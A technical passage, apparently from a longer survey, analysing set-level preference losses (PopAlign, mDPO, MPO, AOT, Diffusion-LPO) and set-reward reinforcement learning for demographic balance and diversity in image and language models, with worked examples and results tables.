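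The short training run used four Nvidia A5000 graphics cards and only a fraction of these images, since the neutral prompts alone had produced 30,000 before filtering.

### PopAlign's results on SDXL

For the test, Li and colleagues wrote 100 new neutral prompts by hand and generated 100 images for each. They used DeepFace, a library of face-analysis models, to estimate the gender and race of each person. They kept the prompts simple, with one person per picture, so that these models would make fewer mistakes.

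Written out, the discrepancy score is

$$f = \Big\| \mathbb{E}_{\text{ideal}}\big[p(u \mid y)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\big[p(u \mid y)\big] \Big\|_2.$$

Here $p(u \mid y)$ is the classifier's list of probabilities for the attribute $u$ (gender or race) in the image $y$, and the double bars denote straight-line distance. The paper does not specify the ideal distribution. If it gives each group an equal share, a model that draws men with probability p has a gender discrepancy of $\sqrt{2}\,|p - 0.5|$, and the worst possible score is 0.707 for gender and 0.913 for six races.

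| Model | Gender discrepancy (lower is better) | Race discrepancy (lower is better) | HPS | Aesthetic score | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | 0.417 | 0.666 | 25.2 | 5.66 | 28.2 |
| SDXL fine-tuned on the winning images | 0.307 | 0.471 | 21.6 | 5.72 | 21.3 |
| SDXL with PopAlign | 0.184 | 0.258 | 25.9 | 5.84 | 28.2 |
| SDXL with CADS | 0.334 | 0.641 | 21.5 | 5.83 | 26.3 |
| SDXL with Dynamic-CFG | 0.307 | 0.552 | 22.5 | 5.76 | 26.4 |
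| SDXL-DPO | 0.294 | 0.642 | 34.6 | 5.71 | 31.5 |
| SDXL-DPO with PopAlign | 0.189 | 0.331 | 33.2 | 5.84 | 31.4 |

PopAlign lowered the gender discrepancy from 0.417 to 0.184. Measured against equal shares, that is a change from a split of about 80/20 to about 63/37. The initial split is close to Gupta and Brown's count of 81% men for SDXL, which suggests that men were the majority here too. For race, if one group dominates and the other five are equally common, the dominant group's share falls from about 77% to 40%. These shares are averages of the classifier's probabilities, so an unsure classifier makes any model look more balanced than it is.

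The trained model probably did not overshoot to 63% women, though the score alone can't rule this out because it gives only the distance from an even split. Li and colleagues tried β values of 1,000, 3,000 and 5,000, and found that a higher β, which means a stronger penalty, gave better images but more bias. If the model had overshot, a weaker penalty would have taken it further from balance. They chose 5,000, accepting a 63 to 37 split in exchange for better images, so the method can get closer to an even split. Changing the normaliser's weight produced a similar trade-off.

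CADS and Dynamic-CFG change how the model generates images, without training, to make them more varied. Both reduced the gender discrepancy somewhat, but CADS hardly changed the racial one, and both lowered the HPS and CLIP scores. General variety is a different goal from balance because, as Li and colleagues point out, a set of white male doctors can vary in hairstyle, lighting and camera angle.

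*Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham et al., 2026) distinguishes between stating an ideal, such as an even split, and stating how far a model may depart from it. Most of the studies it surveys state only the ideal, and so do PopAlign and mDPO.

### Biases that cancel across prompts

The discrepancy formula averages over all the model's images, and Li and colleagues do not describe scoring each prompt separately, so their figures appear to pool all 10,000 images. Opposite biases cancel in a pooled score. A model that draws 90% men for half the prompts and 90% women for the other half would score zero, although each prompt on its own would score 0.566.

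A pooled score can also improve while the results for some prompts get worse. Suppose SDXL draws men 95% of the time for 80 of the prompts and 20% of the time for the other 20, which gives 80% men overall. If training lowers these shares to 75% and 15%, the overall share falls to 63%. The score improves as much as PopAlign's did, but the prompts that already produced mostly women now produce an even larger share of women.

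There is some evidence that this didn't happen. Each winning set contains both genders, so the training data counters a skew towards either gender. In Li and colleagues' sample images for prompts that skew towards women, the trained model's images also look more mixed. But they give no figures per prompt. Since a pooled discrepancy can't exceed the average per-prompt discrepancy, the typical prompt is probably more skewed than 63 to 37.

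In *HoloFair*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) generate images of people described by words such as "aggressive" or "professional". They score each word separately, then combine the model's result on a neutral prompt with its result at the tenth percentile. They report that most of the models they tested looked fair by default but showed bias once the prompt included such a word, which a pooled score could miss.

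### Quality and side effects

On the neutral prompts, all three quality scores stayed level or rose with PopAlign, while fine-tuning on the winning images lowered CLIP from 28.2 to 21.3. When training started from SDXL-DPO, PopAlign lowered HPS from 34.6 to 33.2 but left CLIP almost unchanged.

A model trained to vary gender and race might do so even when the prompt specifies them. Li and colleagues tested this with prompts such as "female engineer", checking whether the classifier's label matched the request. The match rate fell from 99.8% for SDXL to 98.0% with PopAlign and 95.1% with fine-tuning. PopAlign thus raised the rate of mismatches from 1 in 500 images to 1 in 50, which is still low but would matter to a user who got the wrong identity.

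Li and colleagues also tested PopAlign on prompts written by real users, taken from the Pick-a-Pic collection, some of which involve no people. PopAlign did slightly worse than SDXL on these prompts, although they describe it as matching SDXL. HPS fell from 36.2 to 35.4 and CLIP from 32.8 to 32.3, and both drops are larger than the reported margins of error. PickScore, another model of human preferences, was 21.9 for both. Fine-tuning did worse than PopAlign, with an HPS of 33.9.

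Human raters compared sets of five images from SDXL and PopAlign, with three raters for each pair of sets. They generally found PopAlign's sets fairer and roughly equal in quality. However, they were asked to consider colour and subject matter as well as race and gender, so a vote for "more diverse and fair" may partly reflect more varied scenery. Five images are also weak evidence of a model's overall gender split. If the split were the same for every prompt, a model with an 80 to 20 split would produce five people of one gender about a third of the time, and a model with a 63 to 37 split would do so about a tenth of the time.

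The result also has to hold at other generation settings. Classifier-free guidance controls how strongly an image model follows the prompt, and higher guidance usually gives sharper but less varied pictures. SDXL's discrepancy rose with guidance, while those of PopAlign and the fine-tuned model did not rise much, and PopAlign's was the lower of the two throughout. Debiased models still need such checks, according to *Efficient Fairness Auditing Across Guidance Scales in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026), but the checks take a lot of computation because every combination of prompt, setting and random seed requires a separate image.

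All the bias figures depend on automatic labels. *BiasIG* (2026) compared five general image-recognition models, not including DeepFace, with human annotators on 1,000 generated images. The models identified sex correctly in 87% to 100% of cases but race in only 71% to 89%. PopAlign used the same kind of classifier to filter its training images and to score the results, so training may have favoured faces that are easy for this classifier to label.

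### mDPO's sets of six

Wang and colleagues chose 50 occupations, 40 for training and 10 for testing. The three races in their winning sets of six were Black, white and Asian. If each occupation had only one winning set, as the description suggests, the training data contained just 240 winning portraits.

They first fine-tuned the model on the winning portraits for 500 steps. They then trained one model with DPO and another with mDPO, both starting from this fine-tuned model, for 5,000 steps each. For each comparison of images, mDPO draws one noise level and averages the step log-ratios, rather than the log-ratios of finished outputs, over the six images on each side. DPO does the same with one image on each side.

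To measure balance, they used the Simpson index, which ecologists use to describe how varied the species in a habitat are:

$$D = 1 - \sum_j p_j^2,$$

where $p_j$ is the share of images in category j. It equals the chance that two randomly drawn images fall into different categories. For two genders this is the chance of a mixed pair, 2q(1 − q) in the earlier A/B example, and it can't exceed 0.5. For three races the maximum is 0.667.

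| | Original model | Fine-tuned | DPO (k = 1) | mDPO (k = 6) | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.110 | 0.318 | 0.283 | 0.353 | 0.5 |
| Race | 0.124 | 0.454 | 0.447 | 0.516 | 0.667 |

For a single occupation, a gender index of 0.110 corresponds to a split of 94 to 6, and the other three values correspond to about 80 to 20, 83 to 17 and 77 to 23. Wang and colleagues average the index over occupations, so opposite biases do not cancel as they do in a pooled score. The average still does not show how much occupations differ, since some may be nearly even and others almost entirely one gender.

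PopAlign's 63 to 37 and mDPO's 77 to 23 don't show which method is better, because the scoring, base models and race categories all differ. Wang and colleagues report no separate measure of image quality for this experiment, so it is unknown whether the extra balance lowered quality.

### Separating the data from the loss

Li and colleagues report a lower gender discrepancy for PopAlign (0.184) than for the DPO baseline, SDXL-DPO (0.294). The Diffusion-DPO team had already released SDXL-DPO, which was trained on people's choices between individual images based on quality, not on PopAlign's sets. The comparison shows that ordinary quality preferences don't remove the bias, but it can't show what a set-level loss adds when the training data is the same.

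However, the quality preferences did change the gender split, from about 80/20 to about 71/29, while the racial mix hardly changed. *From Preferences to Prejudice* (2025) finds similar side effects in video models. Preference training shifted the mix of genders and ethnic groups, sometimes by a lot, and the effect depended on which reward model the developers used. It often moved bias from one group to another instead of reducing it overall.

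The fine-tuned model in Li and colleagues' table is a better control, because it learned from the same winning images as PopAlign. It achieved 47% of PopAlign's reduction in gender discrepancy and 48% of its reduction in race discrepancy. The other half came from PopAlign's loss, which also uses the losing images and discourages the model from moving far from the original. PopAlign's updates use single images, so this half is not an effect of comparing sets. Ordinary Diffusion-DPO on random pairs from the same winning and losing sets might have done about as well, but Li and colleagues did not test it.

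Wang and colleagues did run that kind of control, training their DPO and mDPO models on the same images. mDPO scored higher by 0.070 for gender and 0.069 for race. But most of its improvement over the original model came from the earlier fine-tuning on balanced portraits, which accounts for 86% of the gain on gender and 84% on race. The DPO model (k = 1) scored slightly below the fine-tuned model it started from, so the extra training helped only with sets of six.

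Chance could explain part of the gap between the fine-tuned model and mDPO. Wang and colleagues used 100 images per occupation to measure the original model's bias. If they did the same in the test, random variation in the images gives each average gender index a standard error of up to about 0.016. mDPO's lead of 0.070 over DPO is then at least three times the standard error of the difference, but its lead of 0.035 over fine-tuning may be only about 1.6 times. These standard errors don't include variation between training runs, and the paper reports no repeated runs.

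As in the random-number test, other conditions favoured mDPO. If it used the same number of comparisons per step, mDPO would process six times as many images, and the shared β (here 1,000) gives larger sets a stronger push.

Noise may explain why the k = 1 model fell below its starting point, which a weaker push does not explain. For an occupation where 94% of the losing portraits show men, half of the single-image comparisons show two people of the same gender, so they contain no information about gender. Differences in pose, lighting and background still affect the loss in those comparisons. With k = 6, every winning set has three women and three men, and averaging reduces the effect of the other differences.

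### Later models and methods

Both experiments date from 2024, when Li and colleagues presented PopAlign at a NeurIPS workshop. Stable Diffusion 1.5 came out in 2022 and SDXL in 2023, and it is unclear how well the results carry over to current image models, which often have a different architecture. No comparison from 2025 or 2026 appears to include either method.

Newer methods have lower reported bias, but they were tested in different set-ups. *Efficient bias mitigation in T2I diffusion models using Concept Graphs* (2026) reports discrepancies of 0.032 for gender and 0.043 for race. If its gender score is calculated with PopAlign's formula and a target of equal shares, 0.032 corresponds to a split of about 52 to 48.

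One recent experiment isolates the effect of set size on a newer model. *Multi-Axis Max@K Reinforcement Learning for Representative Diversity in Text-to-Image Generation* (Onoda, Parmas and colleagues, 2026) describes training Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to cover seven colour categories across several images for the same prompt. A simple rule scored each image's pixels for each colour. Coverage was measured by taking the best score for each colour among 12 images and averaging those scores. It was 0.236 before training, 0.227 after training with a set size of k = 1, and 0.370 after training with k = 7.

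Single images gave no benefit in Onoda and colleagues' experiment, which scores the model's own images. The seven colour scores of an image always add up to one, so a red image earns the same total as a blue one. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, most of the gain came without comparing sets. As in their random-number test, the winning outputs came from an already balanced population, so even single outputs carried information about that population.

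## Losses that pool or sort a set

mDPO scores a set by the average of its log-ratios, and no average can rank a mixed set first. Other losses also use several outputs in each update but combine them in other ways, by adding up exponentiated scores, by sorting the scores or by using a full ranking. Their developers mainly wanted better single answers, but the losses could in principle also express a preference for balance or variety.

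### Adding up exponentiated scores

Training pipelines often produce several scored responses per prompt, and DPO uses only two of them. Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Preference Optimization*, use them all. Their method, MPO, splits the responses into a chosen set and a rejected set. Suppose one draws a single response from both sets combined, with probability proportional to $e^{\beta h}$, where $h$ is its log-ratio. Training maximises the chance that this response comes from the chosen set:

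$$P(S_w \succ S_l) = \frac{\sum_{y \in S_w} e^{\beta h_\theta(x,y)}}{\sum_{y \in S_w} e^{\beta h_\theta(x,y)} + \sum_{y \in S_l} e^{\beta h_\theta(x,y)}}.$$

With one response on each side, this is DPO. With more, it equals σ of the difference between the two sets' scores, where a set's score is $\log \sum e^{\beta h}$. This score is a soft maximum. For a set of k responses, it lies between the highest βh in the set and that value plus log k.

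One chosen response with a high log-ratio can therefore make the loss small even if another has a low one. With β = 1 and two rejected responses whose log-ratios are 0, two chosen responses with log-ratios of 1 give a probability of 5.44/7.44 = 0.73 and a loss of 0.313. If the chosen responses instead have log-ratios of 4 and −2, their average is still 1, but the probability rises to 54.7/56.7 = 0.96 and the loss falls to 0.036. mDPO's average form gives a loss of 0.313 in both cases.

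The strong member also gets nearly all of the gradient. In the second case, the update pushes up the response at 4 about 400 times as hard as the response at −2, even though the model gives the response at −2 a lower probability than the reference model does. Leng and colleagues' All-Pairs loss instead pushes the weaker winner harder.

How much this matters depends on β. Gupta and colleagues list β = 0.01 for all their main runs. At that value, a response gets 2.7 times the weight of another only if its log-ratio is 100 higher, so MPO may have behaved much like an average in those runs.

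A weighted version, W-MPO, also uses the size of the scores that a reward model or judge gave the responses. It puts responses that score above the prompt's mean in the chosen set and the rest in the rejected set, then increases each response's βh by α times the distance between its score and the mean. Suppose α is 0.5 and four responses score 9, 6, 4 and 1, for a mean of 5. At the start of training, plain MPO gives all four a push of 0.25. W-MPO gives 0.41 to the responses scoring 9 and 1, and only 0.09 to the two near the mean, whose labels are least certain.

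The paper gives two versions of the distance it uses for weighting. The main text and the published code use the absolute distance from the mean, while one appendix uses the signed distance. With the signed distance, the rejected response scoring 1 would get less weight than the one scoring 4, so the worst rejected response would count least.

### What MPO does with mixed sets

MPO ranks sets exactly as an additive score would, because $\log \sum e^{\beta h}$ increases with $\sum e^{\beta h}$. It therefore can't rank {A, B} above both {A, A} and {B, B}.

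In the A/B example, with {A, B} as the winning set and losing sets from the reference model, MPO does worse than the additive loss. (MPO requires that the two sets share no response, which holds here if A and B are kinds of output, such as pictures of men and of women.) Write $z = e^{\beta d}$, where d is the log-ratio of B minus that of A. Apart from a constant, the loss is

$$-\,0.81 \log \frac{1+z}{3+z} \;-\; 0.01 \log \frac{1+z}{1+3z}.$$

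The MPO loss falls as z increases, so B's share moves towards 1 whatever β is. The sum form had a minimum because the loss from the rare losing set {B, B} became very large as B's log-ratio rose. In MPO, the loss from that set can't exceed log 3, because the winning set contains one of the three Bs and so always has a probability of at least a third.

The problem is clearer when half the losing sets are {A, A} and half are {B, B}. The sum form then left the model unchanged. MPO's loss has a maximum of 0.693 at the model's starting point and falls towards 0.549 as the model moves towards all A or all B, so any chance imbalance in a batch would start the model moving.

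Gupta and colleagues prove that the loss reaches its lowest value as the probabilities of all rejected responses approach zero. This is a sensible aim for wrong answers, but a set of ten male doctors is rejected because it has too many men, and the model should still produce some male doctors.

### The claim that bias falls with k

MPO also comes with a theorem about bias. Let $a(y)$ be a measurable attribute of a response, such as its length. The bias is the gap between the attribute's average in the trained model, $\mu_k$, and its average over all acceptable responses, $\mu$. With k chosen and k rejected responses per prompt, the theorem states that

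$$\mathbb{E}\,\big|\mu_k - \mu\big| \;\le\; \frac{\sigma_{\max}}{\sqrt{k}}.$$

The bound assumes that the samples are independent, that the attribute's standard deviation is at most $\sigma_{\max}$ for any prompt, and that the model can represent the true distribution given enough data. If the lengths of acceptable answers have a standard deviation of 100 words, the bound is 100 words for k = 1 and 50 for k = 4.

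The average length of the k chosen responses typically differs from the true average by at most $\sigma_{\max}/\sqrt{k}$. The proof sets the trained model's average length equal to the chosen responses' average, but does not derive this equality from the MPO loss or use the rejected responses. The theorem therefore describes a model that copies the chosen responses, which is also what fine-tuning on them would aim to produce.

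MPO can violate the bound. Suppose the attribute is 1 for B and 0 for A, the chosen responses are drawn independently from an even split, and the rejected ones are drawn from the reference model. All the theorem's assumptions hold. With very large sets, the probability in the loss is $(0.5 + 0.5z)/(1.4 + 0.6z)$, which keeps rising with z, so training drives B's share towards 1. The bias therefore approaches 0.5, but under the theorem it should approach zero.

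Even for a model that did copy the chosen responses, the bound is a poor measure of how much larger sets help. It adds up the absolute error for each prompt, but bias is defined by comparing averages over all prompts, where independent errors mostly cancel. With the 64,000 prompts of UltraFeedback, the dataset in Gupta and colleagues' experiments, a standard deviation of 100 words gives an expected error in the average of less than half a word at k = 1.

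### MPO's results

Each UltraFeedback prompt comes with four responses from different language models, scored by GPT-4. In a second setting, close to on-policy training, instruction-tuned models wrote five responses per prompt themselves. A Skywork reward model scored these, and the best two and worst two formed the sets. The table gives length-controlled win rates (in %) on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model judges answers to 805 questions. Length control corrects for the judge's bias towards long answers.

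| Model | Responses | DPO | MPO | W-MPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | stored | 16.6 | 18.4 | 20.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | stored | 16.9 | 18.4 | 20.1 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | its own | 26.8 | 28.2 | 29.5 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | its own | 40.3 | 49.0 | 52.1 |

The largest gain is the hardest to interpret because the two DPO figures for the models' own responses come from a May 2024 paper on another method, SimPO. That paper predates the Skywork reward model, so its DPO models learned from different labels. The comparisons on stored responses are fairer, and plain MPO gains 1.5 to 1.8 points in them. The standard errors reported for the instruction-tuned models are about 1.4 points. On Arena-Hard, Llama 3 8B scored 18.5 with DPO, 18.4 with MPO and 18.5 with W-MPO.

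The evidence that more responses help is stronger. Llama 3 8B Instruct improved steadily as the number of responses per prompt rose from two to eight, and Mistral trained with MPO on a quarter of the data beat Mistral trained with DPO on half. Having several chosen responses also seems to matter, since a variant with only the best response in the chosen set scored 15.2 on Mistral 7B, below DPO.

None of these tests measures how varied a model's answers are. When Gupta and colleagues varied the sampling temperature, which controls how random a language model's choices are, MPO on Mistral 7B scored highest at temperature zero. At that setting a model gives the same answer every time it sees a prompt, so the benchmark can't detect whether the model has lost the ability to give different ones.

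### Sorting rewards

Where MPO lets a set's best member dominate, Alignment via Optimal Transport (AOT) makes the whole range of rewards count. *Distributional Preference Alignment of LLMs via Optimal Transport* builds this method on first-order stochastic dominance. Let $Q_U(t)$ be the value below which a share t of the distribution U lies, so $Q_U(0.5)$ is the median. U dominates V if

$$Q_U(t) \ge Q_V(t) \quad \text{for every } t \text{ between 0 and 1}.$$

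In AOT's unpaired version, U holds the log-ratios of preferred responses and V those of rejected ones. The lowest values in U must be at least as high as the lowest in V, the median of U at least as high as the median of V, and so on up to the highest values, so a higher average for U isn't enough.

Gradient descent needs something smoother than a condition that either holds or fails, so AOT penalises the gap at each quantile and averages the penalties:

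$$\int_0^1 \ell\big(Q_U(t) - Q_V(t)\big)\,dt, \qquad \text{for example } \ell(u) = -\log \sigma(\beta u).$$

For n samples on each side, the loss sorts both lists, matches them in order from smallest to largest, and averages ℓ over the matched gaps. Suppose the preferred responses have log-ratios 2, −1 and 0.5, and the rejected ones −2, 1 and 0. Sorting gives −1, 0.5 and 2 against −2, 0 and 1, with gaps of 1, 0.5 and 1. Every gap is positive, so dominance holds, and the loss at β = 1 is 0.367. If the responses were paired in the order given, DPO's gaps would be 4, −2 and 0.5, and its loss would be 0.873, most of it from the second pair.

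Optimal transport, the problem of matching one distribution with another at the lowest total loss, is normally hard, but sorting solves it here. The loss for each match is ℓ of the difference. In the unsorted pairs, 2 is matched with −2 and −1 with 1, giving gaps of 4 and −2 and a total loss of 2.145. Swapping the partners gives gaps of 1 and 1 and a total loss of 0.626. Whenever two matches are out of order, swapping their partners leaves the sum of the gaps unchanged and brings the gaps closer together, which can't raise the total loss because ℓ is convex. Repeating this until both lists are in order gives the sorted matching, so no other matching has a lower total loss.

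The argument requires values that lie on a line. Points in a plane have no single order to sort by, so finding the best matching takes a search. *An Introduction to Sliced Optimal Transport* (Nguyen, 2025) surveys methods that avoid this search by projecting multidimensional data onto many lines and solving the easier matching problem on each. AOT needs no projection because it has already reduced each response to one number, its log-ratio. But sorting these numbers can't recover whether a picture shows a man or a woman, because the log-ratio doesn't contain that information.

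Sorting does change how a loss treats uneven scores. With two rejected responses at 0 and β = 1, the losses compare as follows.

| Log-ratios of the preferred responses | Average form | MPO | AOT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 0.313 | 0.313 | 0.313 |
| 4 and −2 | 0.313 | 0.036 | 1.073 |

AOT penalises the uneven set for its low-scoring member, while MPO rewards it for its high-scoring one. Neither effect depends on how varied the outputs are, since ten pictures of men can have very different scores and a gender-balanced set of ten can have equal scores.

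### Pooling across prompts

AOT's lists contain responses to many different prompts, so sorting may match a poem with an answer to a mathematics question. The term β log Z(x) in the reward cancels only when both responses share a prompt, as they do in DPO. AOT's unpaired version leaves this term out, so a gap between two log-ratios partly reflects the prompts they came from.

For each prompt, the paired version subtracts the rejected response's log-probability from the preferred one's, which removes the term. It then requires the policy's differences, pooled over prompts, to dominate the reference model's.

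Applying AOT to sets for a single prompt would not produce a preference for balance. In the A/B example with {A, B} as the winning set, sorting gives gaps of 0 and d against {A, A} and of 0 and −d against {B, B}. For these sets of two, the loss is half the sum-form loss plus a constant, so it has the same minimum, which again depends on β.

The result is worse on a large batch. Suppose the preferred responses come from an even split of A and B, the rejected ones come from the original model, and B has the higher log-ratio. Sorting then pairs a preferred B with a rejected A in 40% of the batch. The remaining pairs match A with A or B with B and contribute no gradient. As with mDPO on whole populations, the logistic loss keeps falling as B's share approaches 1. AOT's squared-hinge loss would stop falling once the gap between the log-ratios reached its margin, but the developer would have to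 know which margin gives balance.

The main experiment in *Distributional Preference Alignment of LLMs via Optimal Transport* compares AOT with other losses on Merlinite-7B, a variant of Mistral 7B. All the models were trained on a version of UltraFeedback with one preferred and one rejected response per prompt. The AlpacaEval column gives the win rate with GPT-4 as judge, and the GSM8K column gives accuracy.

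| Method | AlpacaEval (%) | GSM8K (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Merlinite-7B before training | 17.1 | 45.2 |
| KTO | 24.9 | 53.9 |
| DPO | 27.4 | 52.0 |
| IPO | 27.7 | 52.3 |
| AOT, paired | 29.9 | 53.1 |
| AOT, unpaired | 31.3 | 51.8 |

AOT led on AlpacaEval but had no clear advantage on GSM8K or the paper's other benchmarks. Oddly, the unpaired version beat the paired one on AlpacaEval, although it ignores which responses answer the same prompt. The score also rose with the number of samples sorted together, up to 35 per graphics card, the most that memory allowed. This fits the paper's theory, in which the remaining violation of dominance shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n for n samples because, here too, a larger set gives a better estimate of the distribution of rewards.

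AOT can learn from datasets with a single rated response per prompt, a practical advantage over DPO. KTO was the only other method in the comparison that could do this.

### Ranked lists of images

A ranking contains more information than a split into two groups. Four ranked images imply six pairwise comparisons, all consistent with each other. In *Towards Better Optimization For Listwise Preference in Diffusion Models*, Bai, Yu and colleagues (2026) combine users' feedback on the images for a caption into one ranked list and train on the whole list. Their method, Diffusion-LPO, extends Diffusion-DPO with the Plackett-Luce model.

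Plackett-Luce treats a ranking as a series of choices. The judge first picks the best item from the full list, then the best of those that remain, and so on. At each stage an item's chance is proportional to e to the power of its reward, as *Learning to Rank Caption Chains for Video-Text Alignment* (2026) explains in applying the model to video captions:

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \succ \dots \succ y_n \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{e^{\,r(x,y_i)}}{\sum_{j=i}^{n} e^{\,r(x,y_j)}}.$$

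For three images with rewards 2, 1 and 0, the image with reward 2 is chosen first with probability 7.39/11.11 = 0.67, and the image with reward 1 is chosen next with probability 2.72/3.72 = 0.73. Only one image is then left, so the ranking has probability 0.67 × 0.73 = 0.49. The reverse order has probability 0.02. Before training, all the implicit rewards are equal, so each of the six orders has probability 1/6.

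Replacing each reward with β times the log-ratio turns this likelihood into a loss. As *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (2026) notes, the term β log Z(x) cancels at every stage because all the images share a prompt. According to *Follow the Winners* (2026), two earlier methods for language models, LiPO and PRO, train on the same likelihood. The first factor has the form of MPO with a single chosen response, and each later factor has the same form on a shorter list.

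Bai and colleagues report that Diffusion-LPO consistently beats pairwise DPO baselines on visual quality and preference alignment in tests of image generation, image editing and personalised preferences. These results don't show whether a model's images for one caption became more or less alike.

A ranking orders single images, so judges who want gender balance can at best rank men and women equally. If they alternate the genders down the list and put a man first half the time, the loss is symmetric between men and women. It is also convex in the scores, so its minimum gives both the same log-ratio. A model that generates 94% men therefore still does so after training.

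Wang, Ermon and colleagues argue in *Beyond Pairwise Preferences* (2026) that Diffusion-LPO uses mainly the order of the images and ignores how far apart they are in quality. Their alternative, Diffusion LAIR, uses a softmax to convert reward scores into shares that add up to one, then subtracts the average share from each to get the image's weight. With scores of 2, 1 and 0, the middle image gets a weight of −0.09, so training pushes it down. With scores of 2, 1.9 and 0, the ranking is the same, but the middle image's weight is +0.11 and training pushes it up.

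This uses the data more fully, and the loss has a finite target for each image, proportional to its weight. But if every image in the list has the same score, all the weights are zero, whether the list shows ten men or five men and five women.

### Why a better score always helps the set

The earlier proof that a mixed set can't score highest relied on addition, but the result holds whenever raising one member's score never lowers the score of its set. Replacing every member with copies of the highest-scoring output then can't lower the set's score, so no mixed set can be the unique best. The average and MPO's soft maximum both satisfy this condition. AOT's sorted comparison does too, since k copies of the highest-scoring output dominate every other set of size k. The argument doesn't apply to Diffusion-LPO, which doesn't score sets.

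A preference for balance violates this condition. In a set of two doctors, a man is the better second output if the first is a woman, and a woman is better if the first is a man. An output's value therefore depends on the other outputs in the set, so a score assigned to each output alone cannot capture it.

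## Rewarding sets drawn from the current model

Reinforcement learning avoids the limits of additive scores because the score is computed outside the model. At each step, the current model produces k outputs for a prompt, a program or judge scores them as a set, and training makes high-scoring sets more probable. The score can be any function, including one that is highest for a mixed set, and nobody has to assemble winning and losing sets beforehand. Onoda and colleagues used this approach in their experiment with seven colours.

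### The gradient of an expected score

Let $f(x,S)$ be the score of a set S of k independent draws. The goal is to maximise its expected value,

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x,S)\big] = \sum_{y_1,\dots,y_k} f(x,S)\,\prod_{i=1}^{k}\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x).$$

Only the probabilities depend on θ. The derivative of a probability is the probability times the derivative of its logarithm, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum, so

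$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[f(x,S)\sum_{i=1}^{k}\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)\Big].$$

Each term in the sum is the direction that makes one output more probable. To estimate the gradient, one draws a set, scores it and multiplies the sum by the score. The model's parameters are then moved in the direction of this estimate. The score f doesn't have to be differentiable, so it can be a count or a judge's verdict.

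Suppose a pair scores 1 if its two draws differ and 0 otherwise. If the model produces B with probability q and A otherwise, the expected score is 2q(1 − q). Its slope, 2(1 − 2q), is positive when q is below one half and negative when q is above it, so training moves q toward one half and stops there. At q = 0.1, two draws contain 0.2 Bs on average, while a mixed pair contains one, so raising the probability of mixed pairs means producing more Bs. At q = 0.5, two draws already contain one B on average, and the slope is zero.

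The policy still can't produce mixed pairs more than half the time, but it no longer has to represent the reward.

A KL penalty towards the reference model changes where training stops. With β times the divergence for each output, and the 0.9/0.1 reference model from the A/B example, the new stopping point satisfies

$$2(1-2q) = \beta\left[\log\frac{q}{1-q} - \log\frac{0.1}{0.9}\right].$$

With β = 0.1, B's share ends at 0.45 and A's at 0.55. With β = 1, B's share reaches only 0.24. A badly chosen β therefore leaves the model short of an even split but never makes it favor B, whereas the set-level loss with β = 1 reversed the bias and raised B's share to 90%.

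The choice of score matters more. If a set of ten scores 1 whenever it contains both A and B, B's share stops at about 0.37 with β = 0.1, because a set with only one B can already get the full score. Rewarding distinct outputs makes each kind appear but does not require them to appear equally often.

### One credit for the set or one for each member

Multiplying by the raw score gives a noisy estimate, so practical methods subtract a baseline first. What remains is the advantage. A fixed baseline leaves the average gradient unchanged because

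$$\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = \sum_y \nabla_\theta\,\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

Methods differ in how they share the advantage among the members of a set. *Polychromic Objectives for Reinforcement Learning* (Hamid, Orney and colleagues, 2025) gives every member the same advantage. For example, if a set's score is its number of distinct outputs, {A, A, B} scores 2. Sets of three from the 0.9/0.1 model score 1.27 on average, so both As and the B each get an advantage of 2 − 1.27 = 0.73.

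Leave-one-out credit for a member is the set's score minus the score the set would have without that member. Removing an A leaves two distinct outputs, so each A gets 0. Removing the B leaves one, so the B gets 1.

The leave-one-out baseline changes from member to member, but it doesn't bias the gradient. Write $S_{-i}$ for the set without $y_i$. Its score depends only on the other draws, which are independent of $y_i$, so

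$$\mathbb{E}\big[f(x,S_{-i})\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x,S_{-i})\big]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)\big] = 0.$$

*Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* (2025) uses the same rule for single outputs, allowing any baseline that is independent of the sample.

Both ways of assigning credit therefore push the model in the same direction on average. In the example, a B receives an average credit of 0.72 under the shared advantage, and an A receives −0.08. Under leave-one-out, the averages are 0.81 for a B and 0.01 for an A. The gap is 0.80 either way, and adding a constant to every output's credit does not change the average gradient.

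*ViRA* (2026) notes that unbiased choices must be compared by their variance and by which samples they credit. *Minimal Witness Reinforcement Learning* (2026) objects that a shared return doesn't isolate the sample that contributed. *Learning to Correct* (2026) finds that individual credit has lower variance when each attempt has its own reward. When the reward is for the whole set, either shared or individual credit can have the lower variance. For sets of three from the 0.9/0.1 model, the variance of the estimated gradient with respect to B's log-odds is 0.064 with the shared advantage and an exact baseline, and 0.150 with leave-one-out. At an even split, it is 0.328 with the shared advantage and 0.188 with leave-one-out.

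Hamid and colleagues include the shared signal in the definition of their framework, set reinforcement learning. *SPIRAL* (2026), which builds on that framework, describes leave-one-out estimators as "strictly precluded". The calculation above gives no mathematical reason to rule them out, since they estimate the gradient of the same objective.

### Polychromic objectives

Hamid and colleagues wanted to stop reinforcement learning from narrowing a model down to a few successful behaviours. Their polychromic objective multiplies the average reward in a set by its diversity:

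$$f_{\text{poly}}(x,S) = \Big(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} r(x,y_i)\Big)\, d(x,S).$$

Both factors lie between 0 and 1, so a set scores well only if it is both successful and varied.

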